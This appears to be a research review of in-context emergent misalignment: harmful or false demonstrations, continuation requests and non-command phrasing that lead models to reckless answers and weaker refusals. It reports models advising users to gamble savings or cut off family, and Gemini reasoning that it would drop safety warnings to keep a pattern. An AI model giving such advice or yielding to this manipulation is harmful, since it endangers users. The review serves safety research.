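In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models trained further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they put up to 256 examples of insecure code in GPT-4o's prompt without changing its weights. Using other kinds of narrow harmful examples, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that examples in the prompt did cause broadly harmful or reckless answers to unrelated questions. This is called in-context emergent misalignment.

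The experiments covered 11 models from the Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen families. Each prompt had 16 examples of bad advice on medicine, personal finance or extreme sports. In one finance example, a parent asks about a savings account for a child's education, and the answer recommends cryptocurrencies instead. The model then answered an open question on a different subject, such as how to treat a hangover or whether humans should control AI. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish didn't count.

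A second experiment used false but harmless examples, such as the claim that the colour red angers bulls. The table gives the share of misaligned answers for eight of the models.

| Model | After 16 examples of bad advice | After 16 false but harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 15.9% |
| Grok 4 | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4% | 4.5% |
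| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 Max | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0% | 0% |

Without examples, the models gave only one answer that counted as misaligned, which suggested unfriendly but legal ways to keep a neighbour off a lawn. With as few as two false answers in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro advised someone who needed money quickly to gamble their savings. Larger models were more susceptible than smaller ones from the same family in five of nine comparisons and clearly less so in one.

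These rates are probably too low. Two of the researchers labelled 136 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro by hand. One considered 26 of them misaligned, and GPT-4o had missed 9 of those. The other considered 27 misaligned, and GPT-4o had missed 11. It had flagged at most one answer that they considered fine.

The kind of falsehood made a large difference. Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 32.6% of the time after conspiracy theories, compared with 3.1% after logical absurdities such as "not all positive numbers are positive". The absurdities are presumably at least as surprising to a model as well-known conspiracy theories, although nobody measured this. If they are, surprise alone can't determine how much an example influences later behaviour.

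Insecure code again had no such effect, even with 64 examples. But Qwen3 Max answered a question about a hangover with Python code, so the form of the examples carried over to an unrelated question without the harm. Afonin and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between code and ordinary questions stopped the harm from spreading.

### What the models wrote before answering

Bad examples might change what a model treats as harmful, or the model might recognise the harm and give the answer anyway. Some of the models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Afonin and colleagues examined 264 of these reasoning texts to see which explanation fits better. They report that 67% mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. When a user planned to scuba dive in the ocean without any training, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that safety warnings would break the pattern of incorrect answers, and then told the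 user that nothing bad would happen. On another run with the same question, it put safety first and listed the ways the dive could be fatal.

The word counts are weak evidence because they lack a comparison with the reasoning behind safe answers. A model about to warn a user would also write "dangerous". Written reasoning may also leave out what determined the answer.

Better evidence comes from a further experiment, in which the researchers used false but harmless answers as examples and added a short instruction to prioritise either safety or the context. The safety instruction lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate from 24.2% to 1.2%, and the context instruction raised it to 41.2%. The rates for Kimi K2 Thinking and a Qwen model moved in the same directions. Grok 4's rate fell from 7.7% to 4.1% with the safety instruction but did not rise with the context instruction. Afonin and colleagues conclude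 that in-context emergent misalignment comes from a conflict between safety training and a tendency to follow the context.

The effect of the harmful examples looks rather different from structural priming. Amnesic patients repeat the structure of sentences they can't recognise afterwards, so human priming doesn't seem to depend on what people think the task requires. In Gemini 3 Pro, however, a few words about the task almost eliminated the harmful answers.

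### One set of answers, two presentations

A prompt can present a text as an example to imitate or as information to use, so "following the context" could mean either. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They took ten sets of eight harmful answers about finance and ten about extreme sports, and showed each set to Gemini 3.1 Pro in two ways. The demonstrations paired the answers with the requests that had prompted them and presented them as an assistant's earlier answers. The documents reproduced the same answers word for word as excerpts from someone else's text. Gemini then answered 64 questions, 35 of them unrelated to money, physical risk, health or crime. Claude Opus 4.8 judged Gemini's answers by the same thresholds as in the earlier study.

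| Examples and questions | Misaligned after demonstrations | Misaligned after documents | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, all 64 questions | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 |
| Sports, all 64 questions | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 |
| Finance, 35 unrelated questions | 28.6% | 1.1% | 27.4 |
| Sports, 35 unrelated questions | 31.4% | 1.4% | 30.0 |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures or from averages that weight the sets equally, so they can differ slightly from the other two columns.)

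One question came from a person who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, the model recommended breaking off all contact with family and friends at home. After the documents, it said that feeling isolated was normal and suggested learning a few phrases of the language.

The gap was positive for all 20 sets of answers, though its size varied from 11 to 44 points. It also appeared with 35 new questions and four different layouts. Liu and colleagues had two people label 320 of the answers without knowing which condition they came from. After disagreements were settled, the rates based on these labels were 31.3% and 26.3% for demonstrations and 0% and 1.3% for documents, so the gap doesn't depend on the automatic judge.

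In the finance experiment, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 70 times as high after demonstrations as after documents. The average odds ratio for human priming without shared words is 1.67. The estimate of 70 is imprecise because the document condition produced only four misaligned answers, but no plausible correction would bring it near 1.67.

However, the two presentations differ in several ways. The documents leave out the original requests, have a different layout and come from a different speaker. The model's task also differs, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The gap therefore measures the effect of treating a text as behaviour to continue rather than as information to consult, but we can't tell from it which feature of the presentation produces that effect.

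### Which part of the presentation matters

To find out, Liu and colleagues presented one set of eight finance answers in eight ways and collected 128 answers for each.

| Presentation of the same harmful answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without a heading | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
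| Record of an assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| The same record, with a request to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in that manner | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect when a label presented the pairs as mistakes or as cases involving other people. The layout was also not necessary, since documents without it produced the highest rate when the prompt asked the model to continue in the same manner. Liu and colleagues use the term "continuation framing" for presenting earlier answers as behaviour to continue. They think the demonstrations work because they do this, even without an explicit request.

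To test whether a request to continue causes misaligned answers by itself, the researchers wrote safe versions of the documents, each within two words of the length of its harmful counterpart, and used only the 35 unrelated questions. With the request, 54.3% of answers were misaligned after the harmful documents and none after the safe ones, for both finance and sports. Without the request, the rates after the harmful documents were 0% for finance and 1.4% for sports. Each condition had 70 answers, so a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, which is still far below 54.3%.

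Unsurprisingly, a model that obeys a request to continue harmful behaviour behaves harmfully, and one that obeys a request to continue safe behaviour does not. The request's effect on answers about philosophy and creative writing is more surprising, because the documents contained only financial advice. The demonstrations had a large effect without an explicit request, which makes their effect harder to explain than that of the requests.

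Labelling the examples as bad sharply reduced harmful answers, at least in Gemini, as predicted for harm that spreads through content. Nobody measured whether the examples' sentence structure and layout still carried over, because the judge scored only alignment and coherence. The answers may well have resembled the examples in length, tone and sentence structure.

Priming clearly fails to predict this result if we extend it to behaviour, so that a model should repeat harmful advice as a speaker repeats a passive. Ivanova's participants reused the structure of sentences they had good reason to reject. But in Gemini, the same harmful answers in much the same layout lost their effect when a label changed their purpose.

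Liu and colleagues asked models to continue the attitude and decisions in the earlier answers as well as their style, so these requests can't show whether copying the form alone makes new answers harmful. A request to keep only the length and layout of those answers would be a better test. If it also increased harmful answers to unrelated questions, form and harm would be linked in the model. The Python reply about a hangover suggests that the two can occur separately.

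### Who gave the harmful answers

Liu and colleagues also varied the source of the harmful answers, which were either the assistant's own earlier turns in a conversation or the output of a tool (a program the model can call, such as a search engine). In some cases, the final message asked the model to continue in the same manner, and in others it did not.

| Model and subject | Assistant's answers, no request | Assistant's answers, request | Tool output, no request | Tool output, request |
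|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

Earlier harmful answers from the assistant had little effect without the request. With the request, Gemini continued harmful text from either source, while Grok continued it almost only when it came from the assistant. So the speaker matters in some models, but only when the request is also present.

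The difference between the two models is less certain than it looks in the table. Each rate comes from 105 answers based on three sets of examples, and Grok's greater sensitivity to the speaker was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The automatic judge also flagged only two of 11 sampled Gemini answers that followed a request, while a person who rechecked them found all 11 misaligned. Gemini's true rates could therefore be much higher, and the judge could have missed a difference between its two speakers. The same person checked five Grok answers that followed tool output and a request and found none misaligned, which supports the low rates for that condition.

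Priming research has no obvious equivalent of this result. A purely structural account gives no reason to expect the same words to lose their influence when they come from a search engine.

### Models without a gap and a message that removed it

The gap between demonstrations and documents appeared in only some models. Liu and colleagues found no misaligned answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5 with either presentation. Grok 4.1 had gaps of 10.9 points for finance and 12.5 for false beliefs. Kimi K2.5 had a gap of about 6 points for false beliefs and almost none for finance. Smaller open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent gap, even with up to 128 examples. Many of them refused or became incoherent instead.

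GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 were included only in a small screening test with 32 answers per condition. Zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, roughly the rate in Grok. These models are clearly less susceptible than Gemini, whose finance rate in the same test was 40.6%, but the test was too small to show that they are immune.

In Gemini, a system message could remove the effect. System messages come from the developer, and models learn in training to give them priority over what users write. Liu and colleagues used prompts that explicitly asked the model to continue the harmful pattern, and some prompts also falsely claimed authority. Without a system message, between 40% and 56% of answers were misaligned. When a system message described the harmful text as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in each of the four conditions were misaligned. In a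 separate check, the model could still extract facts from text described this way every time.

The message both described the text differently and had higher priority than the request to continue. Liu and colleagues don't present the message as a general defence, because they did not test attacks designed to get round it.

They also tested documents retrieved from a collection in which half the texts were harmful. When Gemini treated these as evidence, 1.0% of its answers to finance questions and 2.6% of its answers to sports questions were unsafe. When the prompt asked it to follow the documents' behaviour, the rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5%. These questions were on the same subject as the documents, so the result shows less about emergent misalignment than about ordinary use of retrieved text. Harm spread less clearly to other subjects, and for finance the increase was not significant after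 correction.

### Do more examples cause more harm?

Research on cumulative priming in humans predicts that each additional demonstration will add to the effect, but by less than the one before. Afonin and colleagues found that misalignment in Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking increased between 2 and 32 examples, more steeply in Gemini. Liu and colleagues found a different pattern in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after demonstrations, excluding incoherent answers.

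| Number of demonstrations | Harmful finance advice | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.6% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 39.7% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 39.7% | 14.3% |
| 16 | 27.4% | 17.2% |
| 32 | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| 48 | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| 64 | 7.8% | 12.7% |

For harmful advice, the effect was strongest with two to eight examples and then declined. But Afonin and colleagues measured growth only with false, mostly harmless statements. In Liu's data for such statements, misalignment rises at first and then stays roughly constant up to 32 examples. The two studies therefore disagree mainly about whether misalignment keeps rising after the first few examples.

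Several differences could explain that disagreement. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test and caution that the decline could come from the particular examples added or from the length of the prompt. Afonin and colleagues averaged over ten runs. The two groups also used different Gemini versions, judges and questions.

Refusals increased as the prompt grew longer, which probably explains the decline for harmful advice. Sixty-four pieces of reckless financial advice look much more like an attempt at manipulation than sixty-four popular misconceptions do. An appendix by Afonin and colleagues also shows little sign of growth as harmful examples are added. After 64 of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were 8%, 2% and 17% for medicine, sports and finance. The average is 9%, compared with about 10% after 16 examples in the main experiment, though the two tests may differ in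 other ways.

The first examples had a far larger effect than human priming would suggest. In a separate control, none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 256 answers without examples was misaligned, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%. Even if the rate started that high, a rise to 40.6% after two finance examples means that each example multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by 6.7 on average. The log-odds version of the toy rule gave a much smaller rise. Neither that rule nor the belief-updating formula of Bigelow and colleagues can produce a decline without a second process that becomes stronger as harmful examples accumulate, such as the detection of manipulation.

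The proportion of false examples matters as well as their number. When all 16 examples were false, 24.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers were misaligned. The rate was 7.9% when three quarters were false and 1.6% when half were, so eight false answers mixed with eight true ones had very little effect. This resembles the effect of opposite primes in people, but true answers are also evidence that the text doesn't come from an unreliable source.

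In published attacks that use many examples, models generally comply with openly harmful requests more often when the context contains more compliant answers. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports a similar loss of safety as hostile conversations continue.

### Inferring a character

Another explanation, besides priming, is that the model infers from the examples what sort of character is speaking and answers as that character would. Harmless examples are the best test of this, because they contain no harmful behaviour to repeat.

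Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his birthplace and taste in music. No answer was harmful or identified him by itself. After about six of these answers, the model identified itself as Hitler half of the time, and the share followed an S-shaped curve that the belief-updating formula fitted well. Its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions it fell less, from about 91 to 74, because many of those questions gave Hitler's views little chance to appear.

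Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or birds had essentially no such effect, even with up to 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues think the effect requires facts that point to a character who is well represented in the training data. In a follow-up with nine characters and thirteen models, Kim, Berczi and Ududec found that models adopted a character half the time after 3 to 10 facts. Harmless characters led to almost no misalignment, but with harmful ones, models expressed the character's typical views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time.

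*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* reports an effect even further from literal repetition, in which models inferred a character from yes-or-no answers to nonsensical questions and acted on it when answering questions about safety. The nonsensical questions were unrelated in meaning to the harmful behaviour.

None of these results can be structural priming, since the harmful views weren't in the prompt. They show that models can infer a character from examples and that the inference can cause harm. The same process would explain why conspiracy theories had much more influence than logical absurdities. People who believe in conspiracies and also give bad advice are a familiar type, but hardly anyone denies that positive numbers are positive.

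Format can still determine when the character appears. Berczi and colleagues mixed facts about Hitler with ordinary AI assistant answers in a prompt, and tagged only one of the two kinds. The model tended to answer as Hitler when the new question had the same marking as the Hitler facts, and more like an assistant otherwise. Tagging the other kind instead reversed the effect. This fits the earlier prediction that form makes harmful answers more likely only where form and harm are already associated. Here, the model had learned the association from the prompt.

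Character inference also explains why harmful answers shown as documents don't spread harm, because an excerpt by a third party is weak evidence of how the assistant will speak. But a record of the assistant's own reckless answers should be strong evidence, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments it had almost no effect without a request to continue. A defender of this explanation could reply that an AI assistant can give bad financial advice by mistake but can't have been born in Austria, so the biographical facts rule out the ordinary assistant much more decisively.

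Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that a general evil character explains emergent misalignment after training. When they rewrote training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, the resulting misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%, so the format of harmful examples matters in training too. They also found that trained models behaved worst on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data, while models with eight evil demonstrations in the prompt showed no such pattern. But the demonstrations were openly evil answers, the training data in that comparison was insecure code, and the researchers seem to have measured similarity to the code in both cases. There was therefore little reason to expect the same pattern from the demonstrations. Still, the comparison suggests caution about applying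 explanations of trained models to prompted ones.

### Following an implied instruction

A simpler explanation is that models treat demonstrations as an instruction to answer in the same way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following predicts their main pattern, in which harm requires both harmful text and a reason to continue it. Instruction following also explains why telling the model to prioritise safety or context changed the results so much. On this view, labelling the examples as negative removes the implied instruction, and a system message overrides it.

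*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) found the same combination in a different task. Seventeen models each read 100 short scenarios in which an agent had already taken three harmful actions, then chose the next step from two safe and two unsafe options. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never chose an unsafe step when the prompt only described the history. When the prompt also told them to stay consistent with that history, they chose an unsafe step in 91 to 98% of cases. When the history was entirely safe, no model given the same instruction chose an unsafe step in more than 8% of cases.

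The absence of a gap in GPT-5.5 may therefore mean only that the model doesn't follow the instruction implied by demonstrations. It may still follow an explicit one, which Liu and colleagues' screening test didn't include. However, the choices in these scenarios continued an existing course of action, so they don't show that harm would spread to unrelated subjects. Rodríguez Salgado also turned off the models' written reasoning where possible.

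Even without the instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose an unsafe step in 76% of cases, or 47% when the options appeared in other orders. It seems to continue the text in its context more readily than the other leading models do, which may be why it was also the most susceptible to demonstrations.

The explanations overlap because a description of a character can serve as an instruction to play that character. Liu and colleagues found that descriptions of a harmful character, without any examples, produced misaligned answers in 68.8% of cases for finance, compared with 41.4% for demonstrations. Biographical facts may also work partly by prompting the model to role-play. Berczi and colleagues mention early findings that the models only sometimes recognise that they are imitating someone.

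Looking inside a model hasn't settled the question. In the open model gpt-oss-20B, Liu and colleagues found a direction in the activations that distinguished one combination, harmful text with a request to continue, from the others. But steering the model along this direction didn't change its behaviour any more clearly than steering it along unrelated directions.

A better test would use records of the assistant's own answers, with no request to continue, and vary how strongly those answers suggest a particular reckless character. If the model infers a character, it should give harmful answers to unrelated questions more often as the evidence for that character gets stronger. If it only follows instructions, harmful answers should stay rare, because the records contain no instructions.

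## Grammatical form and refusal

A model can give a harmful answer to a single request even with no demonstrations before it, and the grammar of the request affects how likely this is. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) found that instruction-tuned models refuse harmful requests less reliably when the requests aren't commands. Demonstrations contain requests too, so anyone who changes their form needs to know how grammar alone affects refusal.

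### Sixteen models and eight forms

The study used a public set of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, all phrased as commands. A language model rewrote each request in seven other forms that differed in features such as tense, voice and mood (whether a sentence is a command or a question, for example). A harmless request such as "Explain how yeast makes bread rise" might become "How does yeast make bread rise?" The researchers tested 16 models from eight families, none of them a leading commercial model. The largest had 70 billion parameters.

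Each model answered every harmful request ten times, and a second model judged the answers. A request counted as a failure if any of the ten answers was harmful. All 16 models failed more often with at least one other grammatical form than with commands. For the worst form, the failure rate was 15 to 71 percentage points higher than for commands, depending on the model. In three of the model families, the larger model had the wider gap.

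Scoring a model by the worst of its ten answers makes failures look more common than they are in a single conversation. If a model answers harmfully 5% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, the gap was 60 points with ten attempts but 24 points when the model gave one answer and always chose the most probable token. The 60-point figure is more relevant to an attacker who keeps trying, and the 24-point figure to an ordinary user.

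Changing a request's grammatical form can also change its meaning. "Write a poem about bread" asks for a poem, but "How does one write a poem about bread?" asks for advice. The researchers checked the rewritten requests by hand and counted only harmful answers, so changes in meaning probably don't explain gaps of this size. Still, the experiment can't fully separate grammar from meaning.

### Whether the models still detect harm

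A model might fail to refuse a harmful request because it doesn't detect the harm when the grammatical form is unfamiliar. To test this, Klerings and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, using only commands. The probes classified each new request by whether its activations were closer to the average for harmful commands or the average for harmless ones. They were right about 70% of the time for new commands and about as often for every other form, compared with 50% for guessing.

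The researchers conclude that the models still represent the harm but don't act on it. This is plausible, but a probe that is wrong in three cases out of ten, tested on only about 60 requests per form, could easily miss a moderate loss of recognition. A probe can also find information that the model never uses.

### A feature for commands

The next experiment tested what causes refusal in Gemma-2 2B. Earlier research had found a refusal signal, a direction in the activations that makes refusal more likely when the signal is stronger. Klerings and colleagues looked for grammatical features that influence this signal. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. A language model had already given the features short labels.

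The researchers took harmful requests that Gemma had answered when they were phrased in a form other than a command, and calculated how much a small increase in each feature would raise the refusal signal later in the network. They chose answered requests because increasing a relevant feature should be able to make Gemma refuse them. They then kept the features that were more active in commands than in that other form, using unrelated sentences so that the subject of the requests would not affect the comparison. Finally, they read the labels of the 50 best candidates in each of the first five layers and tested those that seemed to concern grammar or phrasing.

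The most effective feature had the label "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands". The researchers amplified or suppressed it while the model read a request, much as others had done with steering vectors for sentence structure.

| Change to the feature | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified | 97 harmful requests in other forms that the model had answered | All refused |
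| Amplified | Harmless requests in other forms that the model had answered | 55% refused |
| Suppressed | 100 harmful commands that the model had refused | 23% no longer refused, 8% answered harmfully |
| Suppressed | 25 harmless commands that the model had refused | 36% answered |

Any disturbance might make a model refuse, so the researchers also amplified three randomly chosen features by the same amount. On average, these made the model refuse 18% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, far fewer than the imperative feature did.

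This comparison shows that the feature influences refusal, but not that grammar is the reason. The search had selected features that raise the refusal signal, so this one was almost certain to do better than random ones. A stricter control would use features that have the same calculated effect on the signal but are unrelated to phrasing.

The label is also uncertain, as Klerings and colleagues acknowledge. Several other features worked nearly as well, including two labeled as representing phrases that begin with "how to", which are not commands. In Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found features for "instructions" and for getting guidance, and amplifying them made the models refuse 97% and 98% of the harmful requests they had previously answered. These features may partly represent that somebody is asking for instructions, which is a matter of meaning as much as grammar.

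### Form and harm together

A command isn't enough to make a model refuse; the request must also show some sign of harm. If the imperative feature caused refusal by itself, amplifying it should have affected harmless requests as strongly as harmful ones. It affected only about half of the harmless requests, and these resembled harmful ones. In another test, three models refused at most 1% of everyday commands.

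Klerings and colleagues compare this to a soft logical "and", in which refusal requires both harm and the right form. They go too far when they call the form a necessary condition, and a weighted sum of harm and form fits their results better. In single attempts, Gemma-2 2B answered at most 24 of the 100 harmful requests in any one form, so at least 76 got no harmful answer even when they weren't phrased as commands. Suppressing the feature also rarely led to harmful answers.

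Suppose a model refuses when a request's total score exceeds 3.5 (all numbers here are invented). A clearly harmful request scores 4, a less clearly harmful one 3, a harmless one that looks suspicious 2, and an everyday request 0. Phrasing a request as a command adds 1. The model refuses the clearly harmful request in any form, but the less clear one only as a command (3 + 1 = 4). Amplifying the command feature enough to add 2 to the score makes the model refuse the less clear request in every form, and the suspicious one too (2 + 2 = 4), but not the everyday request. In this example, harm affects the score more than grammatical form does, and form changes the outcome for requests near the threshold.

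### Learned in training

Klerings and colleagues looked for the origin of this dependence in post-training, which turns a base model into one that follows instructions. They examined the public datasets for three model families, Olmo-3, Apertus and Tulu-3, and classified the last sentence of each prompt as a command or a question. Commands made up 59% to 87% of these sentences, depending on the dataset and stage. About 96% of the sentences were in the active voice.

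An imbalance in the data as a whole doesn't explain the result, though. If most examples show a model obeying commands, one might expect it to obey harmful ones more readily too. The relevant factor should be the form of the examples that contain refusals. The safety examples in Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 were more evenly balanced than the rest, yet the models trained on them still had the weakness.

The researchers therefore trained the base model Llama 3.1 8B themselves, on a sample of the Tulu-3 data in which 1% of the examples concerned safety. They trained one version with safety examples phrased only as commands, a second with safety examples in mixed forms, and a third with no safety examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests that produced at least one harmful answer in ten attempts.

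| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands | Safety examples in mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| The worst form after training on commands | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Average of the other six forms | 67% | 41% | 10% |

More varied training cut the failure rate for the worst form from 85% to 8%. It also raised the rate for commands from 0% to 23%, which became the highest rate for any form. The researchers suggest that the rate for commands rose because the second model was trained on fewer refusals of commands and because the other 99% of its training data still rewarded obeying them. Adding new forms without removing any commands might avoid this increase. Scores on four tests of general ability changed by less than three points, but none of these tests measures whether a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful.

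The experiment is good evidence that the form of safety examples affects which requests a model refuses, but weaker evidence about where the original gap comes from. The model without any safety examples already failed far less often with commands than with most other forms, so part of the gap existed before safety training. That part could come from refusals the base model had seen on the web, or from differences in meaning between the versions. A single language model wrote both the varied training examples and the test requests, in the same eight forms. Leaving one form out of training and testing on it would show whether the trained model had learned to ignore grammar or had learned only the forms it was trained on.

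Other experiments support the idea that training can tie behaviour to form. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained models on facts from several subjects, giving each subject its own sentence pattern. A model with 13 billion parameters completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern, but only 40% in a pattern from another subject. It still gave the expected answer 93% of the time when antonyms reversed the meaning of the sentence. With random words in the same pattern, the rate fell to 13%, so the pattern alone was not enough. The researchers also found that associations between subject and sentence pattern can weaken refusals in two instruction-tuned models, and they recommend more varied syntax in training data.

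Whether a grammatical form makes refusal more or less likely depends on the model's training. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) found in *When Style Breaks Safety* that further training on examples in a particular style, such as lists, made models more vulnerable to harmful requests in that style. Adding a few safety examples in the same mix of styles protected the models better than other methods. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), models trained without safety examples responded safely to unsafe content phrased as opinion questions but not to the same content phrased as instructions, so commands are not inherently safer. A model seems to refuse most reliably when its training included refusals of requests in the same form, provided that helpful answers to such requests didn't outweigh the refusals.

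### Questions about food

In their experiment on generated datives, Pucci and colleagues cite another of their papers, *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026), as an example of how a query's wording can affect safety. That paper is about people with eating disorders who ask chatbots for advice. The researchers gave 11,712 prompts to three instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each prompt combined a statement about the user with a request, and most of the statements mentioned an eating disorder.

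Some of the requests were commands for a meal plan or a suggestion, and others were questions about whether the user could eat a particular thing.

| Model | Commands fully refused | Questions fully refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 94% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 56% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 4% | 59% |

Gemma and Llama refused commands more often than questions, as expected from the results on harmful requests, but Qwen did the opposite. The comparison is weak evidence about grammar, however, because the commands and questions asked for different things. A meal plan is much more detailed advice than a yes or no about butter, and some of the questions weren't about food. To isolate the effect of form, the researchers would have had to request the same meal plan as both a command and a question.

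The figures for Qwen are also doubtful. Keyword-based rules counted the refusals and matched human labels almost perfectly on a sample of 268 answers. In that sample, Qwen refused none of the 45 prompts involving an eating disorder or a misleading claim about one, but the rules counted refusals for 46% to 70% of such prompts in the full set. The sample may have contained few of the questions that Qwen tends to refuse, or the rules may have misclassified cautious answers as refusals.

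Prompts that used two names for the same illness give a cleaner comparison. The choice of name changed Llama's refusal rate by nine percentage points in one case, but hardly changed Gemma's. However, this is an effect of vocabulary rather than grammar, and it also varies between models.

Pucci and colleagues relate priming to their finding that answers contained more numbers and restrictive language when the request mentioned calories. But a user who sets a calorie limit has asked for an answer with numbers, so priming isn't needed to explain why the answer contains them.

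Wording also affects behavior other than refusal. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that changing a prompt's syntax affects how secure the resulting code is, although some of the changes also removed some of the request's content. UK AISI's *Ask Don't Tell* found that phrasing affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

### How this differs from priming

These results come from a connection between form and behaviour that the models learned in training and that applies in every new conversation. They are not structural priming, because the models received a single request, with no earlier sentence to act as a prime. The form of the request also didn't reappear in the answer, since a refusal is not a command.

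The contrast is less sharp under the implicit-learning account of priming, in which human priming and language learning are the same process at different scales. A model's training would then be a reasonable counterpart to human priming, as it was in the early experiments that retrained models on one structure.

But although this makes human priming look more like a model's training, training and prompting still affect the model differently. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) compares the influence of a model's context to leftover activation, the other main explanation of priming. The prompt's effect on the model's activations disappears when the conversation ends, while the connection between commands and refusal remains in the weights. The implicit-learning account also concerns how people learn to express a message, not how they learn when to refuse.

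Large models can follow reversed labels in a prompt even when those labels contradict what they learned in training, so demonstrations might also change how a model responds to the grammatical form of a request.

### Crossing the two forms

To test for an interaction, an experimenter could give a model several harmless requests with helpful answers, phrasing the requests either all as commands or all as questions. The experimenter would then add a request that the model sometimes refuses, also phrased as a command or a question. The content of the demonstrations, their answers and any continuation framing should stay the same across the four combinations.

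At least three outcomes are possible. The form of the demonstrations may make no difference, so that only the association from training matters. Demonstrations phrased as commands may leave the model's command feature more active, which should increase refusals of both kinds of request. Or the model may learn from the demonstrations that it answers requests of a certain form, which should reduce refusals when a new request has the same form. The table shows invented refusal rates for each outcome, assuming that an effect multiplies or divides the odds of refusal by 1.5.

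| Demonstrations | New request | No effect | Command feature stays active | Helpfulness carries over to the same form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Command | 80% | 86% | 73% |
| Questions | Command | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Commands | Question | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Questions | Question | 50% | 50% | 40% |

An experiment that uses only questions as new requests can't distinguish the last two outcomes, because in both the model refuses ten points more often after command demonstrations. If the new requests are commands, command demonstrations raise refusals in one outcome and lower them in the other. The model must not already refuse nearly all of these commands, or the refusal rate will have no room to rise.

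A version without demonstrations would show whether the demonstrations raise or lower refusals overall. The experiment should also include harmless requests that look suspicious. Amplifying the command feature made Gemma-2 2B refuse many such requests. If demonstrations written as commands have a similar effect, they should also increase unnecessary refusals.

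## Safe answers as demonstrations

A developer can also fill a prompt with examples of careful answers or refusals of harmful requests. If harmful examples can make a model reckless, these might make it more careful. Liu and colleagues tested Gemini with matched safe documents, but they couldn't detect such an improvement because the model gave no misaligned answers even without examples. Base models and models under attack are better test cases because they give harmful answers more often.

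### Teaching a base model to answer carefully

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, showed that a few examples can make a base model behave much like an assistant. Their method, URIAL, puts the same three questions and answers before every request, along with a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The answers open in a friendly way, list numbered points and close with a summary. One of the questions is "What's the best way to torture a friend who stole my money?" The answer comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something more constructive, rather than giving a curt refusal.

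Lin and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 instructions, of which 200 were harmful. ChatGPT rated the safety of the answers to the harmful ones from 1 to 5.

| Model | Base model, no examples | Three examples | Eight examples | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 1.57 | 4.29 | 4.97 | 5.00 |
| Llama-2 70B | 1.50 | 4.96 | not tested | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B | not tested | 4.92 | 5.00 | 4.75 |

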